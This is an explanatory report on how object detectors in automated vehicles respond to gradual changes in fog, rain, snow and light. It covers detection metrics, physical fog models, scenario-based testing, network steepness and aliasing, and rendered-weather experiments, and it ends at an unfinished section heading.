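# Object detectors under small changes in weather and light, and what sampled tests can show about them

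## What does an object detector do, and what does it mean to test one by sampling?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Automated vehicles use detectors to locate other road users, and robots and surveillance cameras use them too. Fog, rain, snow and darkness all change the image, so a detector that found a pedestrian in clear air may return no box for the same pedestrian in mist. Developers can't run a detector in every combination of weather and light, so they run it in some and draw conclusions about the rest. Whether those conclusions hold depends on how the detector's output changes from one condition to the next.

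### From photograph to boxes

Given a photograph of a street with a parked car and a pedestrian, the network first outputs a long list of candidate boxes, most of which contain no object. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe a current member of the YOLO family, which they call the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. In its dense mode, YOLO26 produces 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for its position and one score per class. The older two-stage design in *Faster R-CNN* (2015) starts from about 20,000 reference boxes for an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. It scores each box for the chance that it contains an object of any kind, then passes the best to a second stage that assigns the labels. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, represent the output of all these networks as a list of candidates,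 each with a score and four corner coordinates.

Two filters then shorten the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that three candidates sit on the parked car with scores of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.55, one sits on the pedestrian with 0.31, and one sits on a litter bin that the network has labelled "pedestrian" with 0.12. The first filter is a score threshold, which at 0.25 removes the litter bin. The second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest remaining box. This removes the two weaker car boxes, leaving one car at 0.91 and one pedestrian at 0.31.

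Most detectors built from convolutional networks still rely on non-maximum suppression, according to Jocher and colleagues. YOLO26 can run without it because its default output layer is trained to give each object a single box, and returns at most 300 boxes per image. The user still has to pick a score threshold, and the pedestrian in the example scores only 0.06 above it. If a little mist lowered that score to 0.24, below the threshold, the car's planning software would receive a list containing only one parked car.

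Confidence scores do not reveal all of a detector's errors. In one night scene in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a Faster R-CNN detector placed its box almost perfectly around a train but labelled the train a bus, with a confidence of 0.999. Li, Cao and colleagues also point out that a score exists only where there is a box, so a missed vehicle has no score at all.

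### Counting hits and misses

Testers compare a detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. They usually measure how well a box is placed by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a predicted box of area 6, a true box of area 9 and an overlap of 1. Together the boxes cover 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, so the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07, which is a clear failure. The measure is stricter than it sounds, because a perfect box shifted sideways by half its width still covers half of the object but has an IoU of only 1/3. A common pass mark is 0.5, which allows a sideways shift of at most a third of the box's width.

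*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines a true positive as a box with the right label and a sufficient IoU, and a false positive as any other box. A real object without a matching box is a miss, or false negative. Each real object can supply at most one true positive, so a second box on the same car is a false positive. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a scouting robot, states this rule explicitly. Where buses and trains are separate classes, a train mislabelled as a bus counts as two errors, a false bus and a missed train.

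Suppose a street has ten vehicles and the detector returns nine boxes, seven of them correct. The detector then has seven true positives, two false positives and three misses. Three ratios can be calculated from these counts.

- Precision is the share of boxes that are correct: 7/9, or 0.78.
- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found: 7/10, or 0.70.
- F1 combines the two as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the three counts: 14/19, or 0.74.

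All of these depend on the score threshold, whereas average precision covers every threshold. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) describes the calculation, which starts with only the most confident box, adds the others in order of falling confidence, plots precision against recall at each step, and takes the area under the curve. With two real objects and three boxes, scored 0.9 (correct), 0.6 (wrong) and 0.4 (correct), the usual smoothing of the curve gives a precision of 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 from there to full recall, so the area is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over all classes. mAP@50 uses an IoU pass mark of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 averages over ten pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95.

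The object with a score of 0.4 helped raise the average precision to 0.83, but a vehicle running at a threshold of 0.5 would miss it, which matters for safety. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes more generally that average precision does not directly give the miss rate at the threshold in use.

F1 at a fixed threshold avoids that problem, but like mAP it is a pooled score, computed over many objects and images together, so it can hide changes in individual detections. Suppose slightly thicker fog makes a detector miss three cars it had detected and detect three others it had missed. The counts and F1 stay the same, although six objects have flipped, meaning they changed from detected to missed, or back, between two nearby conditions.

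### Turning weather into numbers

Testing a detector against "fog" requires a way of saying how much fog. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to clear photographs of city streets with the standard optical model for daytime fog:

I = R × t + L × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here R is the brightness of a point in clear air, L is the brightness of the fog itself, and I is the brightness the camera records. The quantity t is the proportion of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance d, in metres, and β (beta) sets the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t drops to 5 per cent, which is 2.996/β. A β of 0.01 means a visibility of about 300 metres, and a β of 0.06 means about 50 metres.

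If a car is 20 metres away and a pedestrian is 80 metres away, the thinner fog lets through 82 per cent of the light from the car and 45 per cent of the light from the pedestrian. The thicker fog lets through 30 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Contrast falls in the same proportions. The fog adds equal brightness to a dark coat and a pale wall at the same distance, so this cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, leaving the original difference multiplied by t. At 80 metres in the thicker fog, a difference of 100 brightness levels shrinks to less than one level. The same change in β can therefore reduce one object's contrast moderately and nearly erase another object in the same picture.

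The model assumes that fog is uniform and L is constant, though Sakaridis and colleagues note that a constant L is generally valid only by day. Mohamed and Huang (2026) still use the model in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Their software converts a chosen visibility into β and gets the distances from a second network, which estimates depth from a single photograph.

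Testers often rescale such quantities to an intensity that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (the strongest tested). Li and colleagues set t = exp(−0.06sd), where s is the intensity, and use nine equally spaced levels. Equal steps in s change visibility by unequal amounts. The first step reduces it from unlimited to about 400 metres, and the last reduces it from 57 metres to 50.

Darkness and rain need separate simulation methods. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) darkens pictures with a power curve (exponent 1.6 for dusk, 2.8 for night), adds noise, and draws 400 short streaks for light rain or 700 longer ones for heavy rain. The choice of method can greatly affect the results. In preliminary trials that used simple brightness shifts instead of the power curve, the mAP@50 of a YOLOv8 detector at dusk fell from 0.88 to 0.056, which the paper attributes to unrealistic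 artefacts rather than to dusk. An intensity of 0.5 in one renderer may also look quite different from 0.5 in another.

### Conditions, scenarios and test suites

When each effect's intensity is expressed as a number, a weather condition is a point in a space with one axis per effect. This condition space contains all combinations of the intensities under consideration. Driving simulators offer large condition spaces. The experiments in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied cloudiness, precipitation and fog density from 0 to 100 per cent each, along with the sun's compass direction and its height from −90 to 90 degrees.

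Scenario-based testing is the usual framework for choosing points in such a space. It arose because demonstrating an automated vehicle's safety by distance driven would take an infeasible amount of driving. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines its terms. A logical scenario is a type of situation with a range for each of its parameters. For example, a pedestrian crosses 10 to 80 metres ahead of the car, with fog and low light each between 0 and 1. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, for example at 40 metres, fog 0.5 and low light 0.25. A test case is a concrete scenario with a criterion for passing or failing.

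The ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so testers have to choose which ones to test. They may step through each range at equal intervals, draw values at random according to how often they occur on real roads, or search for the settings that look most dangerous. Each method yields a test suite, a finite set of scenes and conditions on which testers run the detector, and leaves other scenarios untested.

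Even a coarse grid takes a lot of computation. With nine levels for each of three effects, Li and colleagues had 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 settings. Their full design had 4,201 settings and covered five effects (fog, low light, rain, snowfall and snow on the ground), with at most three at a time and never rain together with snowfall. They applied the settings to 7,481 images from KITTI, a public collection of labelled driving scenes, which meant more than 31 million image evaluations for each detector. Even so, the grid included no fog levels between 0.5 and 0.625.

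The study computed one pooled F1 for each detector at each setting and compared it with a requirement of 0.65. The performance boundary is the line or surface that separates conditions meeting such a requirement from those that do not. Its position is hard to guess from clear-weather results. YOLO11s had the best clear-weather F1 of the three detectors, 0.782, against 0.734 for Faster R-CNN and 0.699 for RT-DETR-L. But at fog 0.5 and low light 1.0, YOLO11s scored 0.643 and was the only one to fail.

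### Three kinds of sharp response

A response curve plots a detector's output, or its measured performance, against intensity. People who warn that such curves are "sharply non-linear" can mean at least three different things. The figures in this table are invented.

| Response as fog thickens | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep but steady decline (recall over many pedestrians) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
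| Flip at one intensity (one pedestrian) | found | found | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Non-monotonic response (one pedestrian) | found | found | missed | found | missed | missed |

A detector's performance can fall severely as fog thickens and still be predictable between tested densities. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports on a detector for small drones whose mAP@50 fell from 0.956 in clear air to 0.229 in moderate fog and 0.048 in the heaviest fog, where β was 0.14 and visibility therefore about 21 metres. As long as performance never improves as the fog thickens, its value at an untested density must lie between the values measured on either side.

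A detector either finds an object or misses it, so if it finds the object in clear air and misses it in thick fog, the result must flip at some intensity in between. That intensity can vary widely from image to image. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, took 100 images, raised the intensity of each effect in steps of 0.025, and recorded the first intensity at which the detector's result for the best-recognised object no longer matched its result on the original image. For YOLOv11s in fog, that first failure came at 0.611 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.275. With failures spread that widely, the average over all images can fall smoothly even though the detector loses each object in a single step.

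In the non-monotonic case, shown in the bottom row of the table, a tester who tried fog at 0, 0.2 and 0.6 would record three passes and never learn of the miss at 0.4. Pettersen and Zhu call a detector "monotonic in failures" if, for every image, a failure at one intensity implies failure at all higher intensities. With that property, a tester could find the point of failure by repeatedly halving the range, in about six runs per image instead of as many as forty. They wrote that it is unclear whether detectors have the property, and searched step by step. In their snow tests, average confidence fell sharply between intensities 0 and 0.025 and then climbed back. All four detectors dropped at the same point, however, so Pettersen and Zhu suspect that the software that drew the snow caused the drop.

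The case against relying on sampled tests combines two claims. The first is that detectors behave in these ways when weather and light change. The second is that tests at a finite number of points therefore reveal little about the conditions between them. Neurohr and colleagues write that scenario-based testing often assumes smoothness, meaning that slight variations in the parameters lead to slight changes in the result, and that for perception based on machine learning such smoothness "cannot easily be assumed". However, the work they cite for this is a survey of adversarial attacks, in which someone computes small changes to an image to fool a network. Fog is not designed to fool a network, and Pettersen and Zhu observe that adversarial examples typically do not represent bad weather. The first claim therefore needs evidence from weather itself. The second needs a separate argument, because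 a detector could satisfy the first claim if its performance only fell, steeply but steadily, as conditions worsened, and two well-placed tests would then still bound its performance everywhere between them.

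## Why can a small change in weather make a detection vanish?

Light from a pedestrian travels through the air to a camera, and the resulting image goes through dozens of network layers and a few final filters before the detector outputs a box. The effect of a small change in weather can grow at any of these stages. Researchers have measured several of the mechanisms, but mostly by shifting images a pixel or adding random noise, and mostly in image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Detectors usually contain a classifier's layers as their "backbone", so the findings carry over in part. Researchers often infer, rather than measure, that the same mechanisms act in fog and rain.

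### What the camera adds

Fog reduces contrast gradually, but an ordinary image file stores brightness only as whole numbers from 0 to 255. When fog shrinks the difference in brightness between a coat and the wall behind it to less than 1 on that scale, the file can store both as the same number, which removes the edge between them from that frame.

Glare can erase an outline by pushing pixel values past the maximum of 255. Suppose a pale jacket records as 235 and the sky behind it as 250. If glare adds 5 to both, the difference stays at 15, but if it adds 25, both record as 255 and the outline disappears. Automatic exposure can also make a local change affect the whole frame. If bright mist fills much of the view, the camera shortens its exposure, which also darkens a pedestrian in dark clothes standing well in front of the mist.

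All this follows from how cameras work, but it is harder to say how often it makes a detector miss an object. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) sort image faults by the stage at which they arise: the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the transfer of data. They found that the detector YOLOv10-m failed abruptly under simulated camera and system faults. But software applied those faults to finished photographs, so the tests did not include a camera's response to real weather.

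Their measurements also show that a fault's nominal strength can be a poor guide to how much the pixels change. One simulated fault affected gamma correction, the brightness curve that a camera applies to its raw readings, and distorted images far more at the first of its five settings than at the second. A detector could therefore lose an object at setting 1 and find it again at setting 2 without anything odd happening inside the network.

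Image compression can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a classifier on photographs with heavy random noise. It labelled 57 per cent correctly when the noisy images came straight from memory, but only 10 per cent when they came from compressed JPEG files, although people struggle to see the difference. Compression changed its label for one picture from "space shuttle" with 99 per cent confidence to "submarine" with 52 per cent.

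### How steep a network can be

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Many layers then apply ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels. When a unit does switch, the slope changes but the output doesn't jump. The raw scores are therefore a continuous, piecewise linear function of the image, like a surface made of flat facets joined at their edges. Some facets can be very steep. (Many newer networks use smoothed versions of ReLU, which round off the corners.)

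Four ReLU units are enough to produce the non-monotonic pedestrian in the earlier table, who disappears at fog 0.4 and reappears at 0.6. Write R(z) for a unit's output, which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let s be the fog intensity. Take the score

0.6 − 2R(s − 0.2) + 4R(s − 0.4) − 4R(s − 0.6) + 2R(s − 0.8).

At intensities of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the pedestrian's score is 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With a score threshold of 0.25, the detector finds the pedestrian at intensities of 0, 0.2 and 0.6 and misses the pedestrian at 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Real detectors have far more units, so their structure doesn't rule out such curves. Only measurement can show whether training produces them.

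A Lipschitz bound puts an upper limit on the slope. Take two images, x and y, and let ‖x − y‖ be the distance between them: square the difference at every pixel value, add up the squares and take the root. The first layer multiplies the difference by a matrix of weights, W₁. The norm ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any vector, so the difference after the layer is at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖x − y‖. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The second layer stretches what it receives by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on, which for a network f with L layers gives

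‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖x − y‖.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same derivation and includes convolutional layers. The product grows quickly with depth. If each of twenty layers can double a difference, the limit is 2²⁰, or just over a million, for a score that only runs from 0 to 1.

The limit is loose because it combines the worst case at every layer. Suppose one layer multiplies differences in brightness by 10 and differences in colour by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the limit is 100, but together they leave every difference unchanged. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes the general point that multiplied weight matrices partly cancel. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product of norms doesn't account for the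 limited slopes of ReLU units. It covers any unit with a slope between −1 and 1, whereas a ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, and a unit with slope 0 passes nothing on.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, its steepest possible slope, is infeasible. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) notes that it would require checking every linear region, and *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves the problem NP-hard even for two layers. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) therefore bounded the constant from above by the product of the layers' norms and from below by the steepest slope they found at actual images. For ResNet50, a classifier that also serves as a backbone in many detectors, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

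In a toy problem small enough to sample densely, the steepest slope at the training points was 136, the steepest anywhere was about 144, and the norm product was 389. The training points therefore gave a much closer estimate of the true maximum than the norm product did. The slope was steepest near the boundaries between classes, where a small change in the input is most likely to change the predicted class. Training also made networks steeper, and in one small network the steepest sampled slope grew 63-fold.

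Khromov and Singh's slopes describe classifiers under arbitrary changes to the pixels, so we are inferring that steepness also explains why detectors lose objects in fog. The inference is reasonable because weather that looks mild can move an image a long way. A mist that changes every colour value of a 640 by 640 image by one level moves the image a Euclidean distance of √1,228,800, or about 1,108 levels, while turning one black pixel white moves it only about 442.

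### Features that fall between grid points

A convolutional network has a map for each feature, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the feature is present at each place. To save computation, the network repeatedly shrinks these maps, for instance by keeping every second value. By the sampling theorem, shrinking a map this way loses no information only if the sampling rate is at least twice the frequency of the map's finest detail. Most networks are not designed to meet this condition, and the resulting errors are called aliasing.

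Suppose a feature responds sharply at one place, so that a row of its map reads 0 0 8 0 0 0. Keeping only the first, third and fifth values gives 0 8 0. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 8 0 0, and keeping the same positions gives 0 0 0, so the response is lost. A broader response, such as 0 4 8 4 0 0, survives the shift. It gives 0 8 0 before the shift and 0 4 4 after it, with the same total.

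Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured what this does to classifiers. When two images differed by one pixel of position or size, some networks changed their top label in nearly 30 per cent of pairs. That figure came from photographs shrunk and set in a black frame, an unusual kind of input. With ordinary crops, the rates for two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, ranged from 5 to 14 per cent. Sensitivity also grew with depth, and labels read from the early layers changed less than 5 per cent of the time.

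Detectors have the same weakness. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) ran three detectors on four versions of each image, none shifted by more than one pixel in either direction. They then picked the versions that most helped and most hurt the overall score. The gap in mAP@50 between the two selections was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. Because it compares the best and worst cases, this gap overstates the effect of a random shift, but it shows that one pixel can change the outcome. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) reports that shifts of one or two pixels cause strong changes in a network that locates text.

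In 2019 Zhang proposed blurring the maps slightly before thinning them. When Manfredi and Wang retrained Faster R-CNN this way, its gap fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points. This is good evidence that aliasing causes part of the instability, but not all of it. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that non-linear layers also cause aliasing, and that blurring before thinning does not fully remove this aliasing.

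Unlike a shift, uniform fog fades an edge without moving it, so aliasing seems a weak explanation for an object lost in slowly thickening fog. It is a more plausible explanation in rain or snow, because the streaks and flakes are fine, sharp and in a new place in every frame. None of these experiments tested this.

### Clues that weather removes

A network can recognise an object by any clue that worked on its training images, including fine texture, which fog and rain obscure sooner than the object's outline. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture, and that relying more on shape made them more robust. Ford and colleagues note that training on the images from that work, which were altered to encourage the use of shape, brought moderate gains on every kind of image corruption in a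 standard benchmark. This supports the texture explanation for classifiers, but it remains a plausible guess for detectors in real weather.

A detection can also depend on pixels outside its own box. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos inserted foreign objects into pictures and ran detectors on the edited pictures. Other objects, some of them at a distance from the inserted one, sometimes went undetected or received a different label. The experiment didn't involve weather, but snow on a road or fog over a distant kerb would also change the surroundings of a pedestrian who is still plainly visible.

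Azulay and Weiss give the statistics of the training set as the second cause of the instability they measured. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and networks learn to tolerate shifts mainly in pictures that resemble their training images. A detector trained only on images taken in sunshine has had no examples from which to learn what fog changes and which of those changes to ignore.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on scenes from another dataset. At night, YOLO11m lost 22 per cent of its average precision for cars, 35 per cent for people, 78 per cent for buses and 91 per cent for trucks. The training images contained about 140,000 cars, 17,000 people, 7,400 trucks and 2,700 buses, so the two classes with the fewest examples lost the most. Mahin and colleagues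 attribute the differences to size, structure and lighting. The data can't separate these effects from the effect of having few training examples, and the night scenes included only 22 trucks.

### Where a small change becomes a yes or no

A detection can vanish even when the network's score changes gradually. Suppose a pedestrian's score falls in a straight line from 0.60 in clear air (intensity 0) to 0.10 in the thickest fog (intensity 1). The score is 0.27 at an intensity of 0.66 and 0.24 at 0.72. If the filter after the network removes detections that score below 0.25, the detector reports the pedestrian at the first intensity but not at the second, although the score fell by only 0.03.

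A small change can also switch a box's label when two classes have nearly equal scores, such as 0.45 for "truck" and 0.44 for "bus". In an example from Manfredi and Wang, RetinaNet labelled an animal an elephant in one image and a cow in another, with a shift of at most one pixel between the images.

When a detector removes duplicate boxes, a change in one box can affect whether another is kept. Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side, and every box is 40 pixels wide with the same height and vertical position. Two boxes whose left edges are d pixels apart then have an IoU of (40 − d)/(40 + d). The real pedestrians' left edges are at 0 and 28. The detector proposes box A at 0 with a score of 0.80, box B at 13 with 0.60, and box C at 20 with 0.55. The overlap limit for non-maximum suppression is an IoU of 0.5, and B moves by one pixel.

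| | B at 13 | B at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of A and B | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Box B | deleted by A | kept |
| Box C | kept | deleted by B |
| Best remaining IoU with second pedestrian | 0.67 (C) | 0.48 (B) |
| Second pedestrian at a pass mark of 0.5 | found | missed |

Neither C nor its score changed. It disappeared because B escaped deletion and then deleted C.

We know from arithmetic that such flips can occur, but we need experiments to learn how often they do. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) come closest to measuring this in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*. They ran detectors on consecutive video frames with a score threshold of 0.7 and counted the objects that a detector found in one frame and missed in the next. In two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart, Mask R-CNN first found a man and missed a woman, then found the woman and missed the man. Across detectors and videos, between 83.2 and 97.1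 per cent of the objects present in both frames kept the same result.

Tung and colleagues expect the cause to be natural distortions such as sensor noise and changes in light, but they didn't isolate these from the small movements people make in 0.03 seconds. Simple edits such as lossy compression and sharpening raised consistency by up to 5.1 per cent, so fine pixel detail affects consistency.

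They also didn't count how many flips came from the threshold and how many from suppression. The gaps of 5 to 8 points in Manfredi and Wang's results offer a hint. Average precision covers every score threshold, so the gaps must come from changes in the boxes, their labels or the order of their scores rather than from any single threshold.

### How weather differs from an attack

Ford and colleagues connected adversarial attacks to ordinary random noise, which makes their work the best available bridge between attacks and weather.

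Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, and a correctly classified image lies at distance d from that boundary. If we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the answer. That part also has a standard deviation of σ, and the answer becomes wrong when the noise moves the image more than d towards the boundary. A normally distributed quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1 per cent of the time, so an error rate of 1 per cent means that d is 2.33σ.

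The noise as a whole is much longer than that, typically σ√n over n pixel values. The small images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 pixel values each, so noise with σ at 0.1 typically moves an image by 5.54, while the nearest error is 0.23 away. An attacker who knows the right direction can succeed with a change about 24 times smaller than the random noise. For a 640 by 640 colour image, the same formula gives a factor of about 480.

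Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors, most lay at roughly the predicted distance. For images that already contain noise, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the need to assume a flat boundary. If 1 per cent of the noisy versions of an image produce errors, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 2.33σ of an error.

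This reasoning lets us infer successful attacks from errors in noise, but not errors in fog from successful attacks. An attacker may choose any direction in a space with a million dimensions, whereas thickening fog moves an image along a single path. That path is hardly random either, because fog turns the image towards uniform grey and weakens the edges and textures that detection depends on. A network might therefore resist attacks and still fail in fog, or the reverse.

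Ford and colleagues found an example of this when they trained a classifier on noisy images. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 68 per cent under random noise but fell from 60 to 54 per cent in simulated fog. Similarly, a classifier trained against attacks was 55 per cent accurate under the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary one. Evidence from attacks therefore can't replace evidence from weather, or the reverse.

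Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared where ordinary and adversarial errors occur. In a controlled classification task with practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, in cases that people also found difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to changes that produced realistic images removed 90 per cent of the adversarial errors. If detectors behave similarly, a little mist should seldom make them miss a nearby car with a score of 0.91. It should mostly make them miss objects that were already marginal, such as a small, distant pedestrian with a score of 0.27, though a driver would still want to know about the pedestrian.

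### Transformers and large pretrained backbones

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, while many recent detectors use transformers, in which the features of each part of an image depend on those of all the other parts. Detectors descended from DETR, the first transformer detector, have no separate step for removing duplicates, as *FogTTA* (2026) explains. Box B can then no longer delete box C. But the user still applies a score threshold, so a pedestrian can vanish when its score drops from 0.27 to 0.24.Keeping standard suppression out of a detector also doesn't guarantee stability, since CenterNet, a convolutional detector that uses a simpler step in its place, was the least stable in Manfredi and Wang's tests.

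The slope problem is, if anything, worse for vision transformers. Khromov and Singh note that standard ones have no overall Lipschitz bound, because their layers multiply inputs by one another. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, also describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks.

One reason is that a vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, so moving the grid by a few pixels changes which pixels it processes together. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran the pretrained backbones DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the grid in four positions and averaged the outputs. This raised the average IoU by 0.8 to 1.4 points on the task of labelling every pixel of an image. This modest gain shows that the grid's position affects the output. The recent detector RF-DETR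 builds on DINOv2 and may inherit the effect, although Ercan didn't test detectors.

The results for changes in appearance are more encouraging. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the features of DINOv2 and CLIP, another large pretrained model, move under changes such as brightness, contrast and simulated fog. The features did move, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion. Transformer versions of CLIP were steadier than convolutional versions of similar size. In fog, the accuracy of a classifier built on the largest DINOv2 model fell only from 86.6 to 86.1 per cent. These results are averages over many images, so individual predictions could still have flipped. The changes were also meant to be about as strong as ordinary photo editing, so the results are weak evidence about dense fog.

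Mahin and colleagues compared complete detectors directly, and the transformer, DETR, did worst. Averaged over fog, rain, snow and night, DETR kept 69 per cent of its clear-weather mAP@50, while Faster R-CNN kept 80 per cent. But DETR scored only 0.28 in clear weather, half of Faster R-CNN's 0.56. It had evidently not learned the task well, so its losses are weak evidence about transformer detectors in general.

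## What happens when rendered weather is turned up step by step?

To isolate the effect of fog, a tester needs pictures of the same street, with the same cars in the same places, at many fog densities. Real weather rarely provides such a series, so researchers start with clear photographs and add the weather with software. The hand-drawn boxes around the objects stay valid, and any change in the detector's output comes from the software's edits.

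In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) applied image corruptions, including fog and snow, to standard test sets at five fixed strengths. Pettersen and Zhu point out that such benchmarks show how often a detector fails at the chosen strengths, but not the strength at which it starts to fail.

Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, set the strength of rendered weather in physical units instead of on an arbitrary scale. They altered 7,480 KITTI images, adding rain at seven rates, from 1 to 200 millimetres an hour, and fog at seven visibilities, from 750 metres down to 30. Their software simulates falling drops, drawing the near ones as streaks and treating the distant ones as haze. In the heaviest rain, each of six detectors lost at least 12 per cent of its clear-weather mAP, and three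 lost 25 to 30 per cent.

mAP fell roughly in a straight line as the fog thickened. It changed less regularly with rain, a response Halder and colleagues call "chaotic". Chance differences in where the streaks fall should mostly cancel out over 7,480 images, so an uneven pooled curve probably has a systematic cause. One possible cause is the software's abrupt switch between drawing drops as haze and drawing them as streaks, which Halder and colleagues list among its limitations.

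### The first failure in each image

Pettersen and Zhu used much finer steps of 0.025. Their 100 images were 60 dashcam frames and 40 photographs from COCO, a general collection of labelled pictures. They used a software library called Automold to make 41 versions of each image for each of seven effects. They counted a failure when the label of the best-recognised object changed or its new box no longer overlapped the old one enough. The table gives the average intensity of the first failure, with the standard deviation in brackets. A value of 1 means the detector reached full intensity without failing.

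| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.54 (0.25) |
| Rain | 0.62 (0.20) | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.40 (0.21) |
| Snow | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.13 (0.20) |
| Shadow | 0.51 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Sun flare | 0.84 (0.14) | 0.53 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.55 (0.37) |
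| Brightening | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.24 (0.32) | 0.17 (0.28) |
| Darkening | 0.99 (0.02) | 0.91 (0.24) | 0.89 (0.24) | 0.89 (0.28) |

Faster R-CNN did best on every effect and averaged 0.719 over all seven. The two YOLO versions are several generations apart but averaged 0.430 and 0.435, so the newer design brought almost no improvement on this measure.

The average of 0.70 for Faster R-CNN in fog is a poor safety limit because many images fail below it. If the first failures followed a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, half the images would fail below 0.70 and about one in twenty below 0.40. Pettersen and Zhu treat 0.70 as the limit above which relying on the detector is dangerous, but they also suggest that a safe limit may have to take the standard deviation into account.

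The measure could also make detectors look more fragile than they are, because it follows only the best-recognised object. If a picture contains two cars and a little fog lowers the first car's score below the second's, the top box moves to the second car and the test records a failure, even though the detector still finds both. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that using one object per image may have caused errors.

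They also tested whether training on rendered weather delays the first failure. They used four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that a racing team at Oxford Brookes University uses to find cones beside a track. Training with the seven effects and extra pictures of orange cones raised the average first failure from 0.839 to 0.896. The gain was largest for sun flare, from 0.65 to 0.925. In snow, the retrained versions did worse than the original, and the best of them reached 0.697, compared with 0.724. Two further rounds of training, one of them with natural pictures of bad conditions, slightly lowered the overall average.

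### Why a smooth average can hide sudden losses

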